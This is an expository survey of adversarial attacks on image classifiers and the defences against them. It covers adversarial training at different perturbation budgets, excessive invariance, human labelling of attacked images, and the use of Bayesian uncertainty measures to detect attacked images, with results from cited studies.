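*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares random noise with deliberate attacks on networks trained to tell apart pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. The researchers attacked each image and recorded the ℓ2 length of the smallest change they found that caused an error. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image, drawn from a ball whose radius was a multiple of that length. The table gives the share of vulnerable test images on which at least one of the 2,000 random changes caused an error.

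| Radius of the noise | CIFAR-10 | German road signs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the attack | 0.17% | 0.36% |
| 5 times | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| 10 times | 40.6% | 36.1% |

Attacks succeeded on about 90% of the CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet, where the images have far more pixels, noise with ten times the norm of the attack perturbation caused errors on only 2.5% of vulnerable images for one network and 1.4% for another.

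Random noise has to be much larger than an adversarial change to cross a decision boundary, because little of it points towards the boundary. Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat, so that only movement straight towards it helps to cross it. A random change of length r spreads over n perpendicular directions, where n is the number of pixel values, so it typically moves the image only about r/√n in any one of them. Noise would therefore have to be about √n times as long as the smallest adversarial change before a typical draw moved far enough. This factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 for a 224×224 colour image.

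Sutton and colleagues prove that, for a change drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r,

P(error) ≤ ½ (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

This chance shrinks exponentially as n grows. With 3,072 values and noise ten times the distance to the boundary, it is at most about one in ten million per draw. Two thousand draws should therefore almost never cause an error, yet they did for 41% of the CIFAR-10 images. Assuming a flat boundary is evidently too simple. Real boundaries curve, and the attack may not have found the shortest path to the boundary, which would make d smaller than the measured length.

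The same geometry allows a classifier to be both accurate and vulnerable. In another of their models, the images of each class fill a ball of radius 1, and the two centres are only 0.1 apart. Such balls share more than 90% of their volume in three dimensions but almost none in very high dimensions, because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to any flat surface through its centre. If the points are spread evenly through balls with 10,000 dimensions, nearly every point is about 0.05 from the boundary midway between the centres, and on the correct side. The classifier then errs on fewer than two points in a million, but an attacker can push almost any point across the boundary with a change only slightly larger than 0.05.

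The ℓ2 length of noise with a fixed ℓ∞ size grows with √n, so the effect of the noise no longer vanishes as images get larger. In a linear classifier whose weights all have magnitude m, FGSM shifts the score by εmn. If each value moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is εm√n, so the attack is still √n times as strong as the noise.

Robustness to noise is therefore very weak evidence of robustness to attack. Training on noisy images is also a poor defence. Even when Sutton and colleagues added large random changes to their CIFAR-10 training images, the networks remained about as easy to attack and lost a good deal of accuracy.

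### Below and beyond the training budget

Adversarial training pushes the decision boundaries away from the images, so accuracy falls more gradually. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 networks at perturbation budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 and attacked each network at both budgets. They tried standard PGD training, TRADES and AWP, which also perturbs the network's weights during training.

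| Method | Training budget | No attack | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.9% | 19.7% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.6% | 15.9% |

The networks trained at 8/255 kept some resistance at twice that budget, but their accuracy was only 16–20%. Results can be quite different for handwritten digits. An MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 had very little resistance at 0.4.

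Doubling the perturbation budget used in PGD training raised accuracy by 11 points at 16/255 but lowered it by 16 points on unattacked images and slightly at 8/255. With TRADES and AWP, the larger budget lowered accuracy in every test, including the one at the budget used in training.

Addepalli and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to a conflict in training. An image of a frog altered by up to 16/255 can start to look like a deer, but the network is still trained to classify it as a frog. This probably explains some of the loss, but it can't explain all of it, because PGD training faces the same conflict and still gained at 16/255. The failure of TRADES and AWP may have as much to do with how they balance accuracy against stability as with this conflict.

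Their remedy treats two kinds of altered image differently. Training begins with small attacks and enlarges them. Beyond 12/255, it alternates between:

- attacks with a penalty for changing the picture's appearance, for which the network should keep its original prediction
- ordinary attacks, for which the target is a blend of the predictions for the original and for a version altered at least as strongly

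On a larger network than those in the table, this method raised accuracy from AWP's 23.1% to 26.6% at 16/255, and from 56.2% to 58.0% at 8/255. Accuracy on unattacked images stayed at about 85%. The method avoids most of the loss in accuracy on unattacked images that comes from training with large perturbations, but the gain in robustness is modest.

In later work, adversarial training at larger perturbations still lowers accuracy on unattacked images. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a fast form of adversarial training, reports that accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images fell from 87.9% to 67.7% as the perturbation budget used in training rose from 4/255 to 16/255. Some fast methods failed entirely. After training at 16/255, one of them, MultiGrad, labelled 75% of unattacked images correctly, but none under a ten-step PGD attack.

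Another approach is to train on many budgets at once. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) draws the attack's size at random during training and includes a share of unattacked images. A small network trained this way on CIFAR-10 had the following accuracies:

| Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% |
| 1/255 | 86.4% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% |
| 4/255 | 66.7% |
| 8/255 | 43.5% |

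This network is 11 or 12 points more accurate on unattacked images than Addepalli and colleagues' similarly designed networks trained at 8/255, but five or six points less accurate under attacks at 8/255. The comparison is rough, since the attacks may not have been equally strong. An operator who expects mostly unattacked images could reasonably prefer this network.

### When the picture itself changes

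A large enough change turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another. A classifier that keeps the old label is then wrong, but the label still counts as correct when robust accuracy is measured. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues call this failure excessive invariance in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). An invariance attack changes what people see while the classifier's label stays the same, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial attack.

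No single perturbation budget lets a classifier ignore every meaningless change and still respond to every meaningful one, because the norm of a change doesn't determine whether it alters what the image shows. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch in which a change of ℓ2 length 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple. Random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A classifier that ignores every change of this size will miss the pineapple, but one that responds to changes of this size may also respond to the noise.

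Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect distance measure to replace the norm is as hard as solving the original problem. Such a measure would always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, so anyone who had it could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

Researchers tested the problem on MNIST, where networks can resist much larger changes than on colour photographs. Their program altered each digit by finding the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moving the original towards it within the perturbation budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the program succeeded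 on 21% of digits and the researcher on 26%. At 0.4, these figures rose to 37% and 88%.

One of the tested networks came with a mathematical proof that it would keep the correct test label for at least 87% of digits under any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on only 12% of the digits altered by hand within that limit. The proof is valid, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label, and most of the altered pictures now showed a different digit.

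Networks that were more resistant to ordinary attacks did worse on these images. On the program's successful alterations at 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 16% for one trained with PGD at 0.3 and 8% for another robust design. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred and upright, so the training data contain few examples from which a network could learn to respond to these alterations. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data helped, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one.

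A budget of 0.4 is about 102/255, far larger than the usual budgets for photographs. Addepalli and colleagues regard changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible and place the difficult range around 16/255. They also find that low-contrast pictures change their apparent class at budgets that leave high-contrast ones recognisable.

#### How people do at the standard budget

Even a perturbation of 8/255 isn't always safe. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network that leads RobustBench's main list, with 73.7% robust accuracy. They then asked three people and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, to label the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that the network got wrong under AutoAttack.

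People's average accuracy on the whole attacked test set was about 90%, assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. An image counted as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers made the same wrong choice as the network, often because the picture now clearly showed the wrong object. The rest showed no clear object.

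Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.5% and the estimated accuracy of people to 96.5%. Roughly a quarter of the network's apparent errors were therefore on images whose official label had become doubtful, but the network is still 17 points less accurate than the estimate for people.

The 90% figure is only a rough estimate of the ceiling. All three people were on the research team. They were about 25 points more accurate on the original versions of the 2,629 images but still got around one in nine wrong, so some of the pictures were hard to recognise before any attack. The ceiling also depends on the network. Attacks on robust networks tend to add features of another class to the image, whereas earlier work found that images made to fool ordinary networks misled people only when they had very little time to look.

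Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar figure with a different method. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted formulas to the results. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The agreement between the two estimates is some evidence for them, but extrapolating that far from the tested networks is risky.

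### Readable perturbations and a defence that failed

If a large perturbation that changes what a picture shows should also change its label, one might judge a classifier by whether its adversarial images make sense to people. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built their defence around this idea, hypothesising that a model whose adversarial images usually look meaningful to people will also be robust. They describe adversarial images as a failure of alignment between the rule people use to classify pictures, which they can't write down, and the rule a network learns. The two rules agree on ordinary and noisy pictures but differ at points that only a deliberate search will find.

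Their classifier receives copies of each picture at four resolutions, with noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast. They had also noticed that an attack on the network's final answer leaves the predictions of most earlier layers almost intact. They therefore combined the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores, so that no layer can dominate.
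2. Subtract each class's highest score across the layers, so that no class can win through one extreme vote.
3. Give each class its third-highest remaining score, and choose the class with the highest result.

An ensemble of three such classifiers reached 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100 under attack at 8/255, without adversarial training. The evaluation used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, and the CIFAR-10 test covered only 128 images. At much larger perturbations, the attacks produced recognisable pictures. At 64/255, parts of a bicycle's frame became the body of a snake. At up to 128/255, a pear turned into two apples and a cloud became a snowy mountain.

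Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack and cut this defence's robustness to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.8% on CIFAR-100. They tested networks trained with the released code because the larger versions behind the highest reported scores were not public, so the exact robustness of those versions is unknown. But those larger versions rely on the same components, so there is little reason to expect them to be much more robust.

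A standard check would have indicated that the attack was inadequate. The check replaces the network's last layer with one that guarantees every image has an adversarial image nearby, then runs the original attack. An adequate attack should succeed every time, but this one succeeded on only 60% of images.

The readable pictures were misleading because they came from large changes. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found many sharp spikes, which mislead an attack that takes small steps. When they averaged over the classifier's randomness, the loss was much smoother at larger scales but still had small spikes close up. An attack allowed changes of 64/255 or more can follow the broad slope and produce a convincing snake, while a standard attack confined to 8/255 gets stuck among the spikes and makes the classifier look robust. ME-Net, an earlier defence, also produced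 readable perturbations but had low robustness. Many robust networks produce readable perturbations, but networks that fail under small changes can produce them too.

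## Model uncertainty and the case for using it as a detector

Even the top network on RobustBench's main list mislabels about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack at 8/255. A less ambitious goal is to detect attacked images and refuse to label them, rather than label them all correctly. An uncertainty detector tries to do this by rejecting any image for which the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

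An ordinary network's confidence is a poor basis for detecting attacks, because many attacks produce errors with very high confidence. From 2017, several research groups tried uncertainty measures that compare the predictions of many plausible networks instead of relying on one.

### Total, data and model uncertainty

Training normally ends with a single setting of the weights, although many other settings would fit the training images about as well. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead. It starts from a prior distribution, and the training data D turn this into a posterior distribution p(w | D), which favours the settings w that explain the data well. The prediction for an image x is an average over the posterior:

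p(y | x, D) = E[ p(y | x, w) ]

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability, and it is largest if every class is equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum is 0.69 nats for two classes and 2.30 for ten. The total uncertainty about an image is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, use a standard identity to split it into two parts:

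H[ E p(y | x, w) ] = E[ H[ p(y | x, w) ] ] + I(y; w | x, D)

total uncertainty = data uncertainty + model uncertainty

Data uncertainty is the average entropy of the predictions made by each plausible setting of the weights. It is high when the picture is ambiguous, like a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7, and more training data would not remove it. Model uncertainty is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much we would expect to learn about the weights if we were told the true label. If every plausible setting gives the same prediction, knowing the label would not help us choose between them, so model uncertainty is zero.

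Suppose that the posterior contains just two equally likely models, and that there are two classes.

| Predictions of the two models | Average | Total | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99/1 and 1/99 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 99/1 and 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

Total uncertainty is the same whether two models both give 50/50 or each is almost sure of a different class. Splitting it into data uncertainty and model uncertainty shows whether the models agree, as in the first case, or disagree, as in the second.

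The difference between total and model uncertainty matters for a detector because ambiguous pictures are not attacks. Smith and Gal blended pairs of MNIST digits from different classes in two ways. Averaging the pixels gives an unnatural image that looks like a double exposure. Blending the digits inside a generative model gives a plausible digit somewhere between the two, because the model compresses each digit to a few numbers and can rebuild a digit from such numbers. Total uncertainty was high for both kinds of blend, but model uncertainty was high only for the unnatural one. A threshold on total uncertainty would therefore reject badly written digits along with the unnatural images the detector is meant to catch.

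Some researchers use the variance of the predicted probabilities across models instead of the mutual information. Smith and Gal show that the variance, summed over the classes, is the leading term in a series for the mutual information. For the two models that contradict each other, the sum is 0.48 and the mutual information is 0.64, so the approximation is rough, but both values indicate that the models disagree.

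Model uncertainty, measured as mutual information, can't exceed total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction. If an attack makes that prediction 98.2% confident in the wrong class, the entropy falls to 0.09 nats, and model uncertainty can be no higher. Most attacks raise the probability of a wrong class or lower that of the right one, and Smith and Gal point out that lower entropy is a side effect of this.

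### How to estimate the uncertainties, and what it costs

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a deep network, so the available methods produce a set of predictions p₁, …, p_T for each image, one from each sampled model. They estimate total uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction, data uncertainty as the average entropy of the individual predictions, and model uncertainty as the first minus the second. The methods differ in how they obtain the models.

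Dropout sampling is the easiest method to set up. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. If dropout stays on after training, each pass through the network uses a different random subset of units and gives a slightly different prediction. The network needs no extra weights, but each image needs T passes, and the early detection studies set T between 10 and 100. Sampling takes less computation if dropout affects only the last layers, because the earlier layers then run only once per image. Smith and Gal used this arrangement and found that averaging over dropout made their network slightly less accurate than running it once with dropout off.

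A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Ideally, the networks learn different ways of fitting the data, so their predictions differ on inputs for which the data support more than one answer. Five networks need five times as much training time, storage and prediction time as one.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often an independent normal distribution for each weight, and adjusts it to match the posterior as closely as possible. Predictions then use weights drawn at random from this distribution. With normal distributions, each weight needs a mean and a variance. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) note in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* that this doubles the number of parameters for two of the methods they tested. Dropout sampling is a form of variational inference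 that uses an unusually crude distribution.

Li and Gal (2017) explain in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* why variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty. The usual measure of closeness penalises the simpler distribution for putting probability where the posterior has none, but not for leaving out regions where the posterior has plenty. The resulting approximation often covers one cluster of good weight settings and misses the others, along with any disagreement between them.

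Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to the true posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides over a landscape in which low ground represents probable settings. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows it for a number of steps, records where it ends up, and repeats. In the long run the recorded positions are samples from the exact posterior. The steps require gradients of the loss over the training data, and Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, say that the method does not scale to practical applications. (The same two researchers wrote this paper and the one on measures of uncertainty, with their names in the opposite order.)

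HMC can also reduce accuracy. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), a small network trained on MNIST had an accuracy on unattacked digits of 98.4% with ordinary training, 97.4% with variational inference and 91.4% with HMC.

A Gaussian process has no weights and puts a probability distribution directly on functions. A kernel determines how closely the function's values at two images are related, usually less the further apart the images are. With a common kernel and a single training image at distance d, the variance of the function's value is

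σ²(1 − e^(−d²/s²))

where σ² is the variance far from all data and s is a length scale. The variance is zero at the training image, 63% of its maximum at distance s and 98% at distance 2s. To get the three uncertainties, one draws function values at random, turns each into class probabilities and applies the same formulas as before. Some detectors skip this and put the threshold on the variance itself.

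The computation time of an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of training images (N). *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues, 2025) summarises the data with M = 1,000 representative points, which reduces the computation from the order of N³ to NM². For 50,000 training images, this is a reduction by a factor of 2,500. The paper also measures distance between features computed by a neural network instead of between pixels, so the quality of the uncertainty estimates depends on what information the features preserve.

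### The argument for detection

The case for uncertainty detectors has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Attacked images lie away from the images in the training data.
2. A good model is uncertain about images that lie away from its training data.
3. A threshold on uncertainty therefore separates attacked images from ordinary ones.

The argument for using uncertainty to detect attacks assumes that natural images form a manifold, a thin curved surface within the space of all possible arrangements of pixels. An ordinary new photograph lies on this surface, even though it usually differs from every training photograph by much more than 8/255. An attacked photograph is supposed to lie just off it, so the relevant distance is from the surface rather than from the training images.

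#### Gal and Smith's theorem

Gal and Smith turned this argument into a theorem. They count an image as adversarial only if the model labels it with high confidence. The image must also either lie far from the training data or be a slightly changed version of one that the model confidently assigned to a different class. They exclude images that the model mislabels with low confidence, since a detector could reject them.

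Take two classes and a small number τ, such as 0.1. A prediction is confident if the probability of one class is above 1 − τ. Gal and Smith call a Bayesian network idealised if it meets two conditions:

- It fits every training image perfectly, and its predictions do not change under any transformation that leaves the correct label unchanged. Each training image then stands for all its transformed versions too.
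- Each of these images has a small ball around it in which the model confidently gives the correct label. Everywhere outside the balls, model uncertainty is greater than H(τ), the entropy of a prediction with probabilities τ and 1 − τ.

An idealised network has no adversarial examples, and the proof is short:

1. The model's output is continuous and gives each training image's correct class a probability of 1. Around every such image there must be a ball in which that probability stays above 1 − τ. An image inside a ball therefore gets the correct label.
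2. Outside the balls, model uncertainty is greater than H(τ), which is 0.325 nats for τ = 0.1. Total uncertainty is at least as large, so the probability of each class lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The model makes no confident prediction there.
3. Every possible image is either inside a ball or outside all of them, so none can be adversarial.

The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the model is uncertain wherever it might otherwise be confidently wrong, which is nearly the conclusion to be proved. Gal and Smith say that they have not shown that such a network exists, and they acknowledge that the uncertainty of some architectures rises too slowly to meet this condition.

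The balls can also be extremely small, in which case a model could satisfy the theorem by rejecting almost every new photograph. The condition on transformations is meant to prevent this. Gal and Smith illustrate it with two classes of points that lie on two spheres, one inside the other. If rotating the input does not change the model's predictions, a single training point from each sphere is enough to cover both spheres. Without this property, the model would accept only inputs near its training points and reject the rest.

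Nobody can list every transformation that leaves a photograph's label unchanged, let alone build a network that is invariant to exactly those. Bortolussi and colleagues object that it is unclear how to check the conditions in practice. Gal and Smith reply in effect that accurate networks must have learned sensible invariances, because their uncertainty on ordinary test images is low. This is reasonable evidence that a network will not reject too many ordinary images, but it does not show whether the network is uncertain on all other inputs.

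#### Do attacked images lie away from the data?

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues argue in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) that attacks must push images off the manifold, because moving along it can change what a picture shows, while an adversarial change does not. This inference is weak because slightly different lighting moves a picture along the manifold without changing its meaning, and a classifier could make mistakes there too.

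Gal and Smith discuss an earlier counterexample in which a network trained on 50 million points from the two spheres still made errors when an attack could move points only along a sphere. The adversarial points therefore lay where the data were. Gal and Smith answer that a model with the right invariance would not have made these errors. The experiment therefore does not contradict the theorem, but this is little help to someone whose network lacks that invariance.

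They also tested the premise directly. They built a set of synthetic digits (zeros, ones and fours) from a generative model with two adjustable numbers, so that they could calculate how probable any image was. As they attacked an ordinary network with FGSM, the images became less probable, even while the digits still looked like the originals. But these digits vary in only two directions, while each image has 784 pixel values, so almost any change to the pixels would produce an image that the generative model is unlikely to create. This includes random noise that doesn't fool the network. The experiment supports the premise for these digits but provides little evidence about photographs, which vary in far more ways.

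#### Is the model uncertain there?

With HMC, model uncertainty on the synthetic digits rose as the images became less probable, which the argument requires. Dropout did worse: on real MNIST digits, Gal and Smith found "holes" in its uncertainty, regions far from any training image where the network was confident. They searched for the holes by generating images from a grid of points and measuring the network's confidence on each. Of the meaningless images found this way, 76% received a confidence above 0.9, compared with 60% for FGSM. The comparison used only 15 images, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the holes clearly exist.

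Combining several dropout networks with different starting weights removed some of the regions where the model was too confident about inputs unlike its training data. An ensemble without dropout had more of these regions than the dropout ensemble. Rawat and colleagues found a similar problem with one of their Bayesian networks, which was highly confident about images made of random pixels.

#### Would a threshold separate the two groups?

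Even if both premises were true on average, the conclusion would not follow. A threshold works only if nearly all attacked images have higher uncertainty than nearly all ordinary ones. The attacker also chooses the image, so the threshold must catch even the misclassified image with the lowest uncertainty that the attacker can produce. The average uncertainty of the images that one algorithm finds can be much higher than this minimum.

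Harmless images can also differ from the training data. Rawat and colleagues compared attacked digits with digits covered in random noise and found similar uncertainties for both. They interpreted this as a sign that Bayesian networks treat attacked images as unfamiliar. A detector tuned to catch the attacks would therefore probably also reject many pictures from a poor camera.

### The early experiments

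Four studies from 2017 and 2018 reported that attacked images raised the uncertainty of Bayesian networks, and proposed using this increase to detect attacks. Attacks designed to fool both the detectors and the classifiers later overturned the main claims. The results are now mainly of historical interest, though they still show how uncertainty behaves under attacks that aren't designed to manipulate it.

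Li and Gal trained networks with and without dropout on MNIST and attacked them with FGSM, in steps of up to half the pixel range. The ordinary network gave wrong labels very confidently, even when the picture was still clearly a 7, while the entropy of the dropout networks rose with the step size. In another test, an attack used up to 40 small steps to make the network classify other digits as zeros. The dropout networks became confident only when the picture looked like a zero. Li and Gal noted, however, that an attack that keeps its changes small could stay near the training data, and wrote that much more research was needed.

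Rawat and colleagues extended the test to four kinds of Bayesian network, again using FGSM on MNIST, and attacked the average prediction of 100 sampled models. All their measures of uncertainty rose with the perturbation budget, both in this white-box test and when the attacked digits were generated using a separate network. They concluded that Bayesian networks could be the basis for a detector, but did not build one.

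Feinman and colleagues built a detector that combined the variance of 50 dropout predictions with a density estimate, which measures how close an image's features are to those of training images with the same predicted label. They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, using FGSM, iterated FGSM, C&W and an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. The usual measure for such detectors is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unattacked one. Guessing gives 0.5. The detector reached 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on house numbers, with noisy images counted as unattacked.

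These scores depend on more than uncertainty. On some attacks, the density estimate contributed most of the detection performance. Feinman and colleagues also trained the combination on examples of the same four attacks they used to test it.

Smith and Gal used larger images and a network that distinguished cats from dogs. They compared total uncertainty with model uncertainty under FGSM and two iterated attacks. The AUC for model uncertainty was between 0.66 and 0.73 under the iterated attacks, but only 0.53 to 0.56 under FGSM. This was the most realistic of the four studies, and even its best result ranked an attacked image and an unattacked one in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time. In Gal and Smith's tests on the same task with a different architecture, the AUC rose from 0.63 with a single dropout network to 0.77 with an ensemble of five.

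### Why uncertainty need not rise with perturbation size

Once an attack has changed the predicted label, larger perturbations are often harder to detect from total uncertainty, even though they move the image further from the original.

In a linear classifier with two classes, the log-odds of the wrong class is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the right class. It is negative while the predicted label is correct, zero at the decision boundary and positive once the label is wrong. Under FGSM, it rises linearly with the perturbation budget. For example, it might start at −4 and rise by 1 for every 1/255 of budget.

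| Budget | Log-odds of the wrong class | Probability of the wrong class | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | 0.09 |
| 2/255 | −2 | 11.9% | 0.37 |
| 4/255 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.69 |
| 6/255 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.37 |
| 8/255 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.09 |
| 10/255 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.02 |

An attack that barely crosses the decision boundary leaves the entropy near its maximum of 0.69, so almost any threshold would catch it. At 8/255 the entropy is back to the original image's value of 0.09, and at 10/255 it is even lower. A detector with a threshold of 0.3 would therefore reject the image at the perturbation sizes in the middle of the table and accept it at the smallest and largest.

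Entropy behaves like this because it depends only on how evenly the probability is spread across the classes, not on which class has the most. The budget is only an upper limit on the perturbation, so uncertainty depends on where the attack stops as well as on the budget.

A model that measures distance from its training data would behave in the opposite way. The variance of a Gaussian process grows as an image moves away from that data, whatever label the image receives, so large perturbations would be easier to detect than tiny ones. This holds only if the attack increases the distance that the model measures. If the model compares features, an attack may instead move an image's features towards those of genuine images of the wrong class.

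### Measurements at several sizes

Feinman and colleagues ran two versions of their iterated attack. One stopped as soon as the label changed, and the other continued for a fixed number of steps, well past the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 length of the change to the image was 0.48 for the short version and 2.14 for the long one. The table shows how often each version moved the two measures in the direction that would help a detector.

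| Version of the attack | Uncertainty higher than for the original | Density lower than for the original |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the boundary | 83.4% | 76.4% |
| Continues past it | 4.0% | 98.8% |

When the attack went further past the boundary, the network became more certain about 96% of the CIFAR-10 images than before the attack, while the density estimate became more reliable. A detector that relied on dropout alone would therefore have looked excellent or useless on CIFAR-10, depending on when the attack stopped. Uncertainty here is the variance between dropout predictions, so the effect is not limited to total entropy. The effect was weaker on MNIST, where uncertainty rose for 99.2% of digits under the short version of the attack and 60.7% under the long one.

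Smith and Gal's results for total uncertainty fit the same pattern. They attacked their cat and dog network at ℓ∞ budgets of 5 and 10, apparently in levels on the 0–255 scale. These are the AUC scores with dropout sampling:

| Attack | Total, budget 5 | Total, budget 10 | Model, budget 5 | Model, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
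| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

A score of 0.05 is far worse than guessing, because it means that in 95% of pairs the network was less uncertain about the attacked image than about the unattacked one. Rejecting the images with the lowest uncertainty instead would also discard the clearest ordinary photographs, and an attacker could avoid rejection by stopping the attack earlier. Doubling the budget made little difference, probably because the iterated attacks had already gone well past the decision boundary at the smaller budget. They changed about 90% of the labels at both budgets.

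Model uncertainty worked better than total uncertainty as a detector because of how the two measures scored unattacked images. Smith and Gal suggest that many of these images were ambiguous to the network, which raises total uncertainty but leaves model uncertainty low.

The best evidence that model uncertainty can be used to detect adversarial images comes from Gal and Smith's experiment with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on small images of digits. They used the iterated attack with momentum at ℓ∞ limits of 0.1 and 0.2, and compared it with random noise of the same size.

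| Network and budget | Labels changed by the attack | Entropy, attacked | Entropy, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.1 | 52% | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary, 0.2 | 97% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| HMC, 0.1 | 14% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| HMC, 0.2 | 32% | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The ordinary network follows the linear example closely. At a perturbation size of 0.1, about half the labels have changed and entropy is high. At 0.2, nearly all the labels have changed, and the network is more certain about attacked digits than about noisy ones. With HMC, entropy keeps rising, as it should in a model that is uncertain about inputs away from its training data.

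The HMC results are less encouraging for two reasons. At the larger budget, entropy was almost as high for harmless noise (0.53) as for attacked digits (0.59), so an entropy threshold could hardly separate them. The attack may also have been weak. It computed each gradient from a single newly drawn set of weights instead of averaging over many, and it changed only slightly more labels than random noise did.

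Bortolussi and colleagues offer a reason why gradient attacks in particular might struggle. They prove that in infinitely wide Bayesian networks, under certain assumptions about the data, the gradients that point off the data manifold cancel out when averaged over the true posterior, so they give an attack no useful information in those directions. Their HMC networks also resisted a gradient-free attack better than ordinary networks did, so the resistance is probably not just an effect of poor gradients. These results don't show that the networks would be uncertain about all their remaining errors.

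#### Rejection under FGSM and PGD

In December 2025, Yumlembam and colleagues compared several kinds of uncertainty on the same attacked images. Their classifier, a ResNet-50 network, distinguishes photographs from images generated by Stable Diffusion. It was 99.8% accurate on 16,000 unattacked images. They attacked it with FGSM and ten-step PGD at ε of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 on rescaled pixel values, which is probably about 0.6/255, 1.7/255 and 2.9/255 on the usual scale. The table gives the share of misclassified images that each measure rejected. The last column shows the result for a weighted sum of six measures, with weights chosen by an automatic search.

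| Attack | Dropout, total | Dropout, model | Gaussian process variance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.01 | 46.9% | 42.0% | 50.8% | 42.9% |
| FGSM, 0.03 | 46.2% | 46.0% | 67.1% | 53.0% |
| FGSM, 0.05 | 49.0% | 51.3% | 65.1% | 50.7% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 27.8% | 24.5% | 99.7% | 74.7% |
| PGD, 0.03 | 28.3% | 24.8% | 100% | 73.1% |
| PGD, 0.05 | 28.5% | 25.1% | 100% | 74.0% |

The choice of attack affected error rejection much more than the perturbation size did. With dropout, the rejection rate for errors barely changed as the PGD budget grew fivefold, but it was far lower under PGD than under FGSM, as one would expect if PGD pushes images deeper into the wrong class. The Gaussian process rejected more errors under PGD than under FGSM, and it caught nearly all the PGD errors, which fits the idea that it responds to distance from the data.

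Under PGD, the Gaussian process also rejected 22–30% of the images that the classifier still labelled correctly. On unattacked images, its false rejection rate was about 4% for photographs and 2% for generated pictures.

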